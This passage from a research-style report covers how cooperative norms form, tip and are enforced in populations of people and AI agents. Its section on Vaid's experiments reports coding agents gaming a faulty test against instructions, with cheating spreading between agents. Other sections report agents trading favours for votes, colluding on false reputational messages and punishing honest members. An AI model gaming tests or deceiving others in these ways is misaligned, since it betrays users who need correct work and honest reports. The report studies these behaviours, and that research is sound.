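Five of the nine predictions are that there will be no penalty, so the experimenter would need to plan an equivalence test and publish its bounds in advance. In Mutzner and colleagues' experiment, participants' average contributions had a standard deviation of about 21 tokens. With that much variation and bounds of ±5 tokens, the experimenter needs about 300 participants per label for an 80 per cent chance of confirming a true absence of effect, if each participant plays alone with three agents. If three people share a group and their average contributions have a correlation of 0.3, the experimenter needs about 470 participants, or nearly 160 groups, per label, compared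 with about 40 in Mutzner and colleagues' experiment.

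## Changing the share of AI agents and disturbing a settled norm

Researchers can disturb a settled norm by adding AI agents, replacing one model with another, or introducing agents that break the rules, and then measure whether cooperation returns. Much of the evidence on how groups respond is about conventions, so it applies only partly to cooperative norms.

### How the share of AI agents affects agreement

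In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied the share of AI agents in a description game. Each session had 24 players, who all saw the same abstract shape in all 40 rounds. In every round, the program paired the players at random, and each player wrote one English sentence describing the shape. They then saw their partner's sentence and a score for how similar the two sentences were in meaning. This score determined their pay. Players knew that a partner might be an AI agent, but not how many agents there were. The agents ran on an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

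Agreement here is the average similarity between all the players' sentences in the last round:

| AI agents | People | Agreement | Change from all-human group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (0%) | 24 | 0.695 | – |
| 3 (12.5%) | 21 | 0.75 | +8.0% |
| 8 (33.3%) | 16 | 0.53 | −23.1% |
| 12 (50%) | 12 | 0.59 | −14.5% |
| 18 (75%) | 6 | 0.725 | +4.3% |

Chen and colleagues distinguish three regimes by the share of agents in the group. At the lowest share, the agents tended to adopt people's way of describing the shape. At the middle shares, people moved towards the agents more than the reverse, but not far enough for the group to agree. At the highest share, the group agreed again, this time on the agents' way of describing it. People had compared the shape to things in the world, such as a sitting rabbit, whereas the agents listed triangles and squares. The final descriptions scored 0.80 for such comparisons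 at the lowest share and 0.05 at the highest, on a scale from 0 to 1. People were also less happy with the group's final description at the highest share, which the agreement score does not measure.

The agents had this influence because their opening descriptions were far more alike than people's, and because they revised their wording less than people did over the 40 rounds. Agents in the naming game similarly shared a preference from the start. A person therefore reads much the same description from each agent they meet, while other people's descriptions vary widely. Once there are enough agents, copying them is the easiest way to match the next partner.

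To test this explanation, the researchers altered the agents while keeping their share at one third. Agreement fell by a further 9.6 per cent when they told agents to stick to their own wording. When they replaced the model with a smaller one from the same family, agreement rose from 0.53 to 0.725, slightly above the all-human level. The researchers attribute this rise to the smaller model's inconsistency, which left people free to converge among themselves. That can't fully explain it, because 57 per cent of the pairs in the agreement score include at least one agent, so the smaller model's agents must also have ended up agreeing closely with the people. Whatever the reason, the share at which agents become disruptive depends on the model.

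The three regimes are only a plausible hypothesis. The experimenters ran one session at each share, so the curve is based on five independent observations. The lowest share involved only three agents, and the highest only six people. All the sessions used the same shape. Players earned money by matching, so nobody could gain by free-riding. The share was also fixed from the start, so the experiment measured how a convention forms, not whether an established one survives. An experiment could test survival by letting people settle on a convention first and then raising the share of agents in steps.

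Group averages can also hide who is worse off when the share of AI agents changes. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), groups of 20 chose repeatedly between two roads that became slower as more players used them. Equal use would have given everyone a 60-minute journey. A daily message named the road that had been emptier and warned that others might switch to it, so most agents stayed on the crowded road, while people increasingly took the other. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, journeys averaged 71 minutes overall, but 80 minutes for the agents and 44 for the people.

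### Tipping points

A large enough minority can overturn a convention by refusing to follow it. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) had 194 people in ten online groups play the naming game for money, with a pictured face to name. After each group had settled on a name, the researchers added a committed minority of confederates who always used the same alternative name.

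In five groups, confederates made up at most 21 per cent of members, and on average only 6 per cent of the others had switched by the end. In the other five, confederates made up between 25 and 31 per cent, and at least 72 per cent of the others switched. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate was enough to change the outcome.

The threshold is sharp because each convert makes the next conversion more likely. Suppose ordinary members use whichever of two names they have met more often in their last 12 encounters, and choose at random if there is a tie. If 20 per cent of the population is committed to the new name, its use levels off at about 2 per cent of ordinary members. With 24 per cent committed, it levels off at 7 to 8 per cent. With 25 per cent committed, the converts make the new name common enough to produce more converts, until almost everyone has switched. In Centola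 and colleagues' own simulations, the threshold was 24.3 per cent in large populations.

They warn that the 25 per cent threshold is not universal. In their model, it is lower when people have shorter memories and somewhat higher when people are biased towards the established name. A cooperative norm may be easier to overturn than a name, because members who switch to free-riding also keep what they would have given up to cooperate.

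The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention varies widely among language models. Ashery and colleagues started populations on one of two names, filled every agent's memory with successful matches on that name, and then added agents committed to the other name. In one Llama 3 test, 2 per cent was enough, or one agent in a population of 48. One Llama 2 test required 67 per cent. It took more committed agents to overturn the name that a population would usually have chosen for itself than to overturn the alternative. An investigator who tests only one direction of change may therefore greatly misjudge how stable a convention is.

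The result also depends on how long the test lasts. For most models, Ashery and colleagues gave the minority 30 rounds to succeed. Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, simulated simple programs that copy the majority around them while a committed minority moves from place to place. In many set-ups the minority eventually converted everyone, so its size affected when the convention changed but not whether it did. When a run ended before that point, Shymanski and colleagues treated its conversion time as unknown but longer than the run, which is more accurate than recording the convention as stable.

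### Conformity and lasting damage

A population may stay in its new state after the committed members have left. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, showed language-model agents which of two opinions every other agent supported, then asked them to choose one. The prompt offered no reward for agreeing, and the agents had no memory of earlier choices. For nearly all of the nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, one formula gave a good estimate of the probability P that an agent chooses opinion A:

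P = ½(1 + tanh[β(m + h)]).

Here m is the share of agents supporting A minus the share supporting B, β is how strongly the majority influences an agent, and h is the model's own bias towards A. The tanh function rises smoothly from −1 to 1.

Suppose β is 2 and h, the leaning towards A, is 0.1. If the others are evenly divided, an agent chooses A 60 per cent of the time. If 80 per cent of them support B, it chooses A only 12 per cent of the time. That is less than A's current share of 20 per cent, so A loses more support even though every agent slightly prefers it. If h were 0.5, the agent would choose A 40 per cent of the time and A would recover. When β is 2, a population can get stuck on the opinion its agents like less if h is below about 0.27.

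De Marzo and colleagues added stubborn agents to a population of 50 and later removed them. On a question about gender, 35 stubborn agents converted a population of Gemma 3 agents, which kept the new opinion after the stubborn agents left. On energy policy, even 225 stubborn agents changed the population's opinion only while they were present. Lasting change was possible on more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3, compared with about 30 per cent with GPT-5 mini.

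The researchers also raised and lowered the number of stubborn agents in small steps. For some opinions, the population's view at a given number depended on whether that number was rising or falling, an effect called hysteresis. It would be useful to vary the share of AI agents in a mixed population in the same way. If cooperation collapsed when the share rose above 40 per cent but returned only when it fell below 20, cutting the share to 30 would not restore cooperation.

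The agents in this experiment lost nothing by holding an opinion, so the experiment does not show that conformity would outweigh a gain from free-riding. Conformity can also protect a good norm by bringing back members who stray from it, but this protection may weaken as a population grows. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, found that how strongly agents follow the majority depends on the size of the group as well as the model, and that above a certain size a given model's agents no longer coordinate.

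### Adding agents that always cooperate

Committed agents can also be cooperators. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, ran 108 public goods games, each with ten players and a multiplier of 3. Each game included zero, one or two programs that contributed everything in all ten rounds, and the other players were language-model agents. Without the programs, the agents' contributions started at about 55 per cent of their wealth and fell by roughly 3 percentage points per round. One program stopped the decline, and two turned it into a slow rise. The programs helped more than the earlier calculations for unconditional helpers would suggest.

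To see whether the effect lasted, Hu and colleagues had each agent play a single round with nine supposed strangers and no altruistic programs. The agent kept only a summary of its own beliefs. Agents that had played with altruists did not contribute significantly more than agents that had not. The model an agent ran on mattered much more. Gemini 2.5 Flash remained generous, while GPT-4.1 gave very little, although it gave more if it had played with two altruists in games where everyone's contributions were public. Hu and colleagues conclude that the agents had complied with a norm without internalising it.

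This test may be too demanding. People follow norms in Bicchieri's sense only if they expect others to do so, and an agent facing nine strangers has little reason to expect cooperation. A person who sincerely followed the norm might also hold back. A fairer test would remove the altruists and let the same group play on. If contributions held up, the altruists would have helped to establish a norm, whereas a renewed decline would mean that cooperation had depended on their presence.

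Replacing one AI model with another also changes the mix, and a model's behaviour among its own copies may be a poor guide to the result. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) reports that Qwen agents defected completely in a public goods game among themselves, but one Qwen agent among four Claude agents cooperated 99.5 per cent of the time over 20 rounds. When Qwen was grouped with Grok, another defecting model, and there was no manager, both drifted towards contributing nothing. An investigator should therefore replace agents one at a time as well as all at once, because a group may keep cooperating with one member prone to defect but not with two.

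### Showing members a violation

A violation can spread even if the violator does not intend to change the norm. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests, and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

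When GPT-5.6 Luna agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94 per cent cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, but only 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work did. One accepted cheat had a smaller effect on other models, raising the cheating rate from 9 to 86 per cent in GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent in GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

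An accepted cheat may spread because it looks permitted or shows other agents how to cheat. Vaid separated these explanations by showing agents the same cheat with different labels. When Vaid added a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent, so approval matters, but most agents still copied. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34 per cent of the agents who then saw them cheated, so publicly rejecting a violation can still teach others how to commit it.

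Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours and one planted agent cheated in every round. Cheating rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. But the spread depended heavily on the task, and on a second problem none of 3,055 agents cheated. The experiments that changed only the label are stronger evidence of causation, since neighbours in a network may behave alike for other reasons.

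The effect could continue after the violation. When agents started a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, 70 per cent of those who had seen cheating accepted cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those who had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 per cent. Researchers who test recovery should report whether the agents keep their memories, because restarting them may remove most of the effect.

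No people took part in these experiments. Cheating harmed whoever wanted correct code but did not harm the agent's teammates, so it broke a rule without being free-riding in the usual sense. A test for a mixed population would expose people and agents to the same violation, in a game where it harms the other members.

### A worked disturbance test

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose 40 groups, each with 14 people and 6 AI agents, play a repeated public goods game until contributions settle. The investigator publishes the following plan in advance:

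1. **Baseline.** Record contributions for 20 rounds. Everyone gives about 70 per cent of their tokens, with no upward or downward trend. Choose 20 groups at random to disturb and leave the other 20 alone as controls.
2. **Shock.** In the disturbed groups, make all six agents contribute nothing for ten rounds, as they might after a faulty update, then restore them.
3. **Recovery threshold.** Count a group as recovered once its people's average contribution has stayed within 5 percentage points of the control groups' average for ten rounds in a row.
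4. **Time limit.** Stop 40 rounds after the shock ends.

The threshold applies only to the people because the group's average would fall from 70 to 49 per cent during the shock even if none of the people reacted. The investigator reports the restored agents' contributions separately.

| What happens | How to read it |
|---|---|
| People stay within 5 points of the controls throughout | The norm withstood a shock of this size, so try a larger or longer one. |
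| People give less, then meet the threshold in time | The norm recovers. Report how far contributions fell and how long recovery took. |
| People give less and level off well below the controls | The group has probably tipped into a worse equilibrium. Use smaller shocks to find the tipping point. |
| People are still increasing their contributions at the limit | The result is undecided. Record the recovery time as longer than 40 rounds. |
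| The controls decline too | The norm had not settled, so the test must start again with a longer baseline. |
| People recover but the agents do not | The norm now holds only among people, who may be supporting free-riders. |

Each group counts as one observation. Even if all 20 disturbed groups recovered, the true failure rate could be as high as 14 per cent (the upper limit of a one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval).

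Recovery time does not measure how much a group loses before it recovers. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) uses a score that compares performance with an undisturbed baseline both before and after the worst point. Groups of people and groups of GPT-4 agents harvested apples alongside a bot that took too many, while the experimenters occasionally removed apples at random. People scored higher, and the agents did better when they could communicate. But the study compared every group with the same baseline, so a group that always performed poorly would score badly even if the shocks did not affect it. Comparing disturbed groups with controls of the same kind, as in the plan above, avoids this problem.

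A simple calculation before the test can show how recovery depends on the restored agents' behaviour. Suppose people give whatever the whole group averaged in the previous round. By the tenth round of the shock, they are giving about 3 per cent. If the restored agents immediately return to giving 70 per cent whatever the others do, people's contributions return to within 5 percentage points of the baseline by the ninth round after the agents are restored. If the agents also match the previous average, everyone stays at about 2 per cent, even though the fault that caused the collapse is gone.

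## Choosing how a norm is enforced

In the last example, contributions stayed near zero even after the faulty agents were working again, because every member was waiting for the others to contribute first. Enforcement can end such a deadlock by making free-riding worse for the free-rider than contributing. Members can fine free-riders, refuse to help people with bad reputations, or appoint an official to police the group. Each of these methods burdens someone, and they fail in different ways.

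### Paying to punish

In *Altruistic punishment in humans* (2002), the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter showed how strongly fines can affect contributions to a public good. Participants played six ordinary rounds of a public goods game and six rounds in which they saw what everyone had contributed and could then pay to reduce another member's earnings. The groups changed after every round so that no two people met twice. Contributions fell in the ordinary rounds and rose quickly when people could punish. According to Teo's summary of this experiment and a later one, people gave about 3 of their 20 tokens in the final round without punishment and about 15 in the final round with it.

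Punishers in this experiment lose money, and if a free-rider reforms, only strangers benefit. Many people punish anyway, partly because free-riding makes them angry, but an AI agent that cared only about its own earnings would not punish.

Even in a lasting group, each member would prefer that somebody else punish free-riders. In the four-player game from the start of the report, a free-rider gains 62.5 tokens. Suppose that each token spent on punishment removes three from the target. If the other three members spend 11 tokens each, the free-rider loses 99, but two of them would have been enough, since they would remove 66. Each member can therefore save 11 tokens by leaving the punishment to the other two, and still receive 37.5 tokens when the free-rider starts contributing. But if all three reason this way, nobody punishes the free-rider.

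Henrich and Boyd (2001) describe punishers as providing a public good that other cooperators exploit, which is the second-order free-rider problem. They add that punishing cannot spread beyond a modest share of the population, even if it brings the punisher some private benefit.

Punishment also costs the group tokens. In the example, the three punishers spend 33 tokens and destroy another 99, so the group loses 132. A reformed free-rider adds 50 tokens per round to the group's total, so the group needs three rounds of cooperation from them to recover the loss.

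### Punishing those who do not punish

In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed a solution called a metanorm, under which members also punish anyone who sees a breach and lets it pass. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt the simulation Axelrod used to test the idea. Each of its 20 agents repeatedly gets a chance to defect, which gives the defector 3 points and takes 1 from each of the others. An agent that notices can give up 2 points to take 9 from the defector. Agents differ in how boldly they defect and how readily they punish, and those that score well leave more copies in the next generation. Without a metanorm, cooperation usually collapses.

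The metanorm gives agents a selfish reason to punish. Suppose each agent has a 10 per cent chance of noticing any given act. If an agent ignores a defection, each of the 18 agents not involved may notice this and take 9 points from it. If they punish what they notice with probability v, the agent expects to lose 18 × 0.1 × v × 9 = 16.2v points. It would lose 2 points by punishing the defector, so punishing is the better choice once v exceeds about one in eight.

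Axelrod concluded that metanorms could prevent defection if the starting conditions were favourable enough. Galan and Izquierdo, who had far more computing power, ran the same model for much longer. They found that metanorms failed to prevent defection most of the time, whatever the starting conditions, and that slight changes to the settings could reverse the results.

Agents may also stop enforcing the metanorm. Axelrod assumed that they are exactly as willing to punish a bystander as a defector. *Analysis of Norms Game in networked societies* reports that willingness to punish bystanders dies out unless the modeller ties it to willingness to punish defectors in this way. But *The evolution of metanorms*, a replication that generally supports Axelrod, did not find the link necessary. Anyone relying on a metanorm should therefore run the simulation for a long time and let the two kinds of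 punishment vary separately.

### Punishment among language models

*Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami, 2024) recreated Axelrod's game with seven GPT-4 agents. Each agent could take a test honestly and score about 50 points, or cheat and score about 30 more. The program then revealed who had cheated, and the agents discussed the scores. During the discussion, an agent could give up 20 points to take 90 from another. The prompt specified how bold and how vengeful each agent should be.

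Agents in groups that were both bold and vengeful punished the most, but not always to defend honesty. In two of the ten runs with such groups, almost everyone cheated, and agents that punished cheating were punished for disturbing order. In two others, an honest agent punished a cheat and another cheat retaliated. Horiguchi and colleagues count punishing punishers as a kind of metanorm, but here it protects cheats, which is the reverse of what Axelrod intended. *In Search of Machine Normativity* finds it unsurprising that language models enforce norms in recognisably human ways, since they learn from human data.

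The size of the penalty matters too. Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, had eight agents share restaurant bills, so each gained by ordering the expensive meal. Some agents were told to order it until somebody punished them. When the language model chose the severity of punishment, this strategy took over the population. When each punishment cost the punisher 1 point and the target 3 or 6, strategies that always cooperated and punished replaced it. The experimenters ran each version only once. They also assigned the strategies and programmed the agents to copy successful ones. The result therefore shows that severe enough penalties work if agents punish as instructed, but not that agents would choose to punish.

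Teo's public goods experiment of June 2026 let agents choose whether to punish each other, at the usual price of 1 token to remove 3 from another agent. The agents ran on six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model. The option to punish did not increase cooperation at any size, and final-round contributions were 0.25 to 2.32 tokens lower with it than without it. The agents already gave between 8 and 16 of their 20 tokens without punishment, so they had less room to improve than people did, but they still had some.

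In three of the six models, agents that contributed more received more punishment. People sometimes punish generous members too, often when free-riders take revenge on those who punished them. Revenge does not explain the agents' behaviour, because punishment received in one round hardly predicted punishment given in the next. Two of the three models also punished high contributors in the first round, when there was no earlier punishment to avenge. Only the largest model clearly targeted low contributors. Teo regards these patterns as provisional, since they changed with model size and prompt wording. The models are also small and no longer current. Even so, a developer who plans to let agents fine one another should first check whether they fine low contributors or high ones.

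### Gossip

Reputation avoids part of the second-order problem, because refusing to help a free-rider saves the refuser money. But somebody has to supply information about how others behaved. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether self-interested language-model agents would supply it to one another. The agents played a repeated donation game in which no pair met more than once. Only the recipient saw what the donor did, and then posted a public message about it in one of five tones, from praise to criticism. Later donors could read all the messages before deciding whom to help.

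In theory, cooperation through gossip has the same threshold as in repeated play, c/b, but everyone defecting is also an equilibrium. Without gossip, six of the eight models tested never helped anyone, and the other two helped 8 and 36 per cent of the time. With gossip, all eight helped at least 60 per cent of the time, and five of them helped at least 94 per cent of the time.

When the agents knew which round would be the last, models trained to reason mostly refused to help, even when gossip was possible. A good reputation has no value after the final round, so a selfish agent defects in that round. It then has no reason to protect its reputation in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Some ordinary chat models cooperated anyway, so a researcher who tested only a chat model could mistake a general habit of helping for a response to reputation.

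Zhu and colleagues also tested groups that included defectors. When one agent always defected, the others helped it less and less as reports accumulated. Two colluding agents defected, praised each other and falsely criticized everyone else. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than the colluders, because they compared the messages with their own experience. Cooperation dropped sharply when agents could send only a 0 or a 1 and had not agreed what these meant. Even with an agreed meaning, several models did worse than with open-ended messages, which can convey why an act was good or bad.

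These results are encouraging, but the test was short. Each agent acted as a donor only four times, and each model had five runs. Results also varied widely for some models, such as Qwen3, which helped 69 per cent of the time with a standard error of 24 points. Agents could not escape their records by taking new names, as they might in an open market.

### When a justified refusal looks like free-riding

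A message can explain why someone refused to help, but an observer who sees only the refusal may misread it. In the earlier example, Ann lost Ben's good opinion by refusing to help Carl. People in her position must either help a free-rider or risk their reputation. Researchers call this the punishment dilemma, and it gets worse as private opinions diverge.

*Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity* (Pires and Santos, 2025) models a population in which people sometimes meet an AI agent with a fixed strategy. All copies of the agent hold the same opinion of each person. People judge the agent only by whether it helps, an assumption based on experiments in which people judged machines by their actions and humans by their intentions. Under most of the assessment rules studied, cooperation among people rose even when only a small share of their encounters were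 with the agent. These encounters also made it easier to tell free-riders from people who had refused to help for good reason.

A simple calculation shows that a shared acquaintance can reduce disagreement between observers. In the earlier example of private opinions, two observers who used stern judging and each made mistakes 1 per cent of the time eventually disagreed about half of the population. If one in ten of each person's actions is instead towards an AI agent whose reputation both observers agree on, their disagreement settles at about 15 per cent.

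However, agreement about the agent's reputation is not enough. If everyone thinks the agent is bad, stern judging gives a good reputation to anyone who refuses to help it, including free-riders, who never help anyone. An agent with a good reputation is a better test, because conditional helpers help it and free-riders do not. The model also depends on people judging the agent in the same simple way, and Pires and Santos did not test the model on people.

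### Language models as judges

People may also ask an AI system who deserves a good reputation. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) studied what would happen if people adopted the system's judgments. They gave 21 language models 43,200 short stories in which a donor helped or refused to help a recipient. Each prompt included the model's supposed earlier opinion of the recipient and asked whether the donor was now good or bad.

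Nearly all the models approved of helping a good person and disapproved of refusing one. They differed about recipients with bad reputations. Most approved of helping them but disagreed on whether refusing was acceptable, which places these models between image scoring and simple standing. The researchers then calculated how often people would cooperate if everyone used a given rule and shared the same reputations, with a benefit five times the cost:

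| Assessment rule | Models that came close to it | Predicted cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Llama 3.3 70B | 96% |
| Simple standing | Newer versions in most families were moving towards it | 75% |
| Image scoring | Claude 3.5 Haiku, and many older or smaller models | 51% |
| Shunning | None closely, though Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B leaned towards it | 24% |

The best model to use as a judge depends on whether people share a common record or hold private opinions. With private opinions, Llama 3.3 70B's rule produces almost no cooperation, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's still produces a moderate amount. Private opinions are likely if people consult different models, since one model may approve of a refusal that another condemns.

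Prompting models to consider the wider effects of their judgements does not solve this. When Pires and colleagues told models that their verdicts could influence others and that the goal was to maximise cooperation, all the models tested moved towards image scoring. This shift would help where opinions are private, but where they are public, a model that had been following simple standing could lower cooperation from 75 to 51 per cent. Asking models what would happen if everyone judged as they did, the test central to Hutchins's proposal, had no consistent effect. It led Llama 3.1 8B to judge every action as bad, including helping a good person.

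The verdicts of nearly all the models also varied with the gender and cultural background that the names suggested. An operator should check for this before using any model as a judge. The 21 models are no longer the latest, so the rules in the table may not apply to newer ones.

### Stating the rule

A fine tells people that somebody objects to what they did, but not what they should have done. Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues (2013), in *Punish and Voice*, tested whether stating the norm would make fines more effective. Groups of four people played 30 rounds of a public goods game with 20 tokens per round. In rounds 11 to 20, some groups could fine members, some could send a message saying how much one should contribute and why, and some could do both. These were the average contributions:

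| What members could do in rounds 11–20 | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 16–20 | Rounds 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 6.25 | 10.65 | 3.75 |
| Send a message | 8.33 | 9.90 | 5.05 |
| Do both | 8.23 | 14.46 | 9.08 |

Groups with both powers contributed most and hardly needed the fines. Their members gave an average of 0.16 punishment points, compared with 1.24 in groups that could only fine, and earned 31 per cent more. They also kept contributing more after the experimenters withdrew both powers. The groups that could only fine began about 2 tokens lower, which accounts for part of the gap in contributions. Compared with their own first ten rounds, groups with fines alone raised their contributions by 4.4 tokens and groups with both powers by 6.2.

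In Bicchieri's terms, members learn from the message what others think they ought to do, and the fine gives them a reason to comply if they need one. Messages alone worked at first, but compliance declined once members saw that nothing happened to those who ignored the messages.

The content of the message may matter. Andrighetto and colleagues cite an experiment in which people could combine fines with points of disapproval. Contributions rose, but the fines still reduced the group's earnings. Unlike the messages in their own study, a disapproval point does not name an amount or give a reason. They also cite a study in which cooperation lasted longer when people had talked at length without being able to fine one another. Stating the norm seems most useful when it sets a clear standard and fines are available but rarely necessary.

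### Managers and elections

A group can also avoid the second-order problem by making punishment one member's job. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* tested this with groups of five language-model agents. The agent with this job, called the manager, saw what each member contributed and could spend up to 10 tokens per round on punishments and another 10 on rewards. Each token spent took three tokens from the target or gave it three.

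The paper reports that Grok agents contributed something in 16 per cent of decisions without a manager and in all of them with one. But the agents with a manager could also talk to each other, and in a separate experiment being able to talk, without a manager, raised Grok's figure from 4.5 to 95 per cent. Mixed groups that could all talk provide a better comparison. Every such group that included Qwen, the model most prone to free-riding, cooperated 9 to 19.5 percentage points less without an elected manager, while the one group without Qwen hardly changed. A manager therefore seems useful mainly when a group has a persistent free-rider.

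Models that cooperated well as group members did not always manage groups well. Grok contributed little when left alone, yet the groups it managed did almost as well as those managed by Claude, the best manager. GPT-4o cooperated reliably but rarely used its powers as manager, and its groups earned less.

Paying the manager 5 tokens per round encouraged agents to trade favours for votes. Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok made such offers only when the job was paid, and Qwen made more than twice as many with pay as without. GPT-4o made none in either case. Secrecy had a smaller effect. When agents could not see who had punished them or why, Grok's rate of broken promises rose from 0 to 4.3 per cent and GPT-4o's from 0 to 2.4 per cent, while Qwen's stayed at about 21 per cent.

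Elections almost never removed a manager. Groups of identical agents re-elected theirs in all 27 elections, and mixed groups replaced theirs in only 4 of 48. In the mixed groups, managers often stayed because challengers split the opposing vote. These groups were also already cooperating almost fully and had little reason to want a change, though the paper treats the low turnover as a failure of democracy. A better test would be to install a manager who punishes unfairly and see whether the group votes it out.

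Each condition had only five trials, and the results can vary widely. Gemini agents with no manager and no communication cooperated in 96 per cent of decisions in one experiment and 55.5 per cent in another. It is also unclear whether people would accept an AI manager, although participants in Makovi and colleagues' experiment gave a bot about as much credit for punishing selfishness as they gave a person.

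### Enforcement can sustain a bad norm

In their 1992 paper *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson argue that punishment can sustain any norm, whether or not it is cooperative. Their model includes "moralists", who follow the rule and punish anyone who breaks it, anyone who fails to punish a breach, and anyone who lets such a failure pass. When moralists are common, a member who follows the rule but never punishes does no better than any other offender. Breaches are also rare, so moralists seldom bear the burden of punishing.

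This argument holds even if the rule benefits no one. Suppose four players have 100 tokens each, and a rule requires each of them to burn 62. If a player refuses, each of the other three spends 7 tokens to remove 21 of the offender's. The offender ends with 37 tokens, while a player who obeys ends with 38, so obeying is better. If players who fail to punish face the same penalty, they will also prefer to punish. The rule can then last indefinitely, although everyone would have 100 tokens without it.

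The cheats in Horiguchi and colleagues' study are a small example of agents enforcing a harmful practice. A pointless rule can have side benefits, as the taboo on harmless berries did, but an investigator has to measure them. Finding out whether a norm is good requires comparing how everyone it affects, including people outside the group, fares with and without it.

An investigator choosing between the methods can start with what each requires and the signs that it is failing:

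| Method | Information needed | Who bears the cost | How it typically fails | How that shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members fine one another | What each member did | Punishers and their targets | Members leave punishing to others, or fine the generous | Fines dry up while free-riding continues, or high contributors pay most of them |
| Members also fine those who do not punish | What each member did, and who saw it | Everyone who punishes | Willingness to punish bystanders dies out, or offenders punish their critics | Bystanders go unpunished, or punishers lose more than offenders |
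| Gossip | Honest reports and lasting identities | Those who lose help, since messages are nearly free | Members lie, change names or know when the game will end | Reports contradict the record of actions, or cooperation falls as the end approaches |
| An AI system judges reputations | The action and the recipient's reputation | People who lose help through a wrong verdict | Different models disagree, or the judge condemns justified refusals | The same case gets different verdicts, or people who refuse free-riders lose their good names |
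| Members state the rule and can fine | An agreed standard and what each member did | Mostly those who break the rule | Nobody backs the words with fines | Members keep demanding more than they give |
| A manager punishes and rewards | What each member did, and what the manager did | The manager, and whoever pays any salary | The manager trades favours or punishes unfairly | Rewards follow votes, and fines do not follow contributions |

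## Recognising when no norm will settle

A population can fail to cooperate even when the payoffs would support a norm and members have the means to enforce it. The right response depends on the kind of failure. If a norm is forming slowly, the investigator only needs to wait, but if everyone has settled on defection, waiting achieves nothing. Adding fines before making a diagnosis can be a mistake. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* reports that agents running on a typical model bought punishments in 97 per cent of runs, and that contributions fell furthest in the models that spent most on them. (Falling contributions may have provoked the fines as well as resulting from them.)

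### Five patterns that a poor average can hide

| What is happening | Cooperation over time | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No norm forms | Wanders, or stays at a middling level | Members differ as much at the end as at the start |
| A norm forms slowly | Rises, perhaps too slowly to notice | Members gradually become more alike |
| Cooperation cycles | Jumps between high and low within each run | Few rounds fall in between |
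| Several local norms form | Steady and middling overall | Cooperation depends on who meets whom |
| Members settle on defection | Steady and low | Members behave alike and expect defection |

*In Search of Machine Normativity* first tests for a norm by checking whether members become more similar. If the differences between them do not shrink, there is no regularity to explain. The paper also notes that researchers have treated a norm as established at anywhere from 35 to 100 per cent adoption, so investigators should set their own threshold before the first run.

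Averaging over runs hides cycles. If each run spends half its time near 95 per cent cooperation and half near 5, the average of a hundred runs is a flat 50 per cent. Local norms can also be hidden, in this case by averaging over pairs. Suppose there are two groups of ten, whose members always cooperate within their own group and never with the other. Each member has nine potential partners inside the group and ten outside, so random pairing gives 47 per cent cooperation, which looks like a half-formed norm.

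*Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) uses different thresholds for entering and leaving a state, to avoid counting every small fluctuation as a collapse. A population enters the cooperative state when cooperation rises above 90 per cent and leaves it when cooperation falls below 70 per cent. It enters the defecting state when cooperation falls below 10 per cent and leaves it when cooperation rises above 30 per cent. An investigator can then report how long the population stays in each state.

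Steady defection is still ambiguous, because it can come from two habitual defectors or from two tit-for-tat players who are each answering the other's last defection. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, trained programs to recognise such strategies from simulated games with occasional errors, then used the best one to label language models' play. But no program can distinguish the two strategies if the record contains only mutual defection. The investigator can tell them apart by making one partner cooperate for a few rounds. The other will start cooperating again if it plays tit-for-tat, and keep defecting if it is a habitual defector.

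### How long to watch

Suppose cooperation rises by a tenth of a percentage point per round, with random fluctuations that have a standard deviation of 10 points. After 50 rounds, the estimated slope has a standard error of about 0.1, as large as the slope itself. After 100 rounds, the standard error is about 0.035, and the rise is fairly clear. If one round's fluctuation carries over into the next, the rise takes more rounds to detect.

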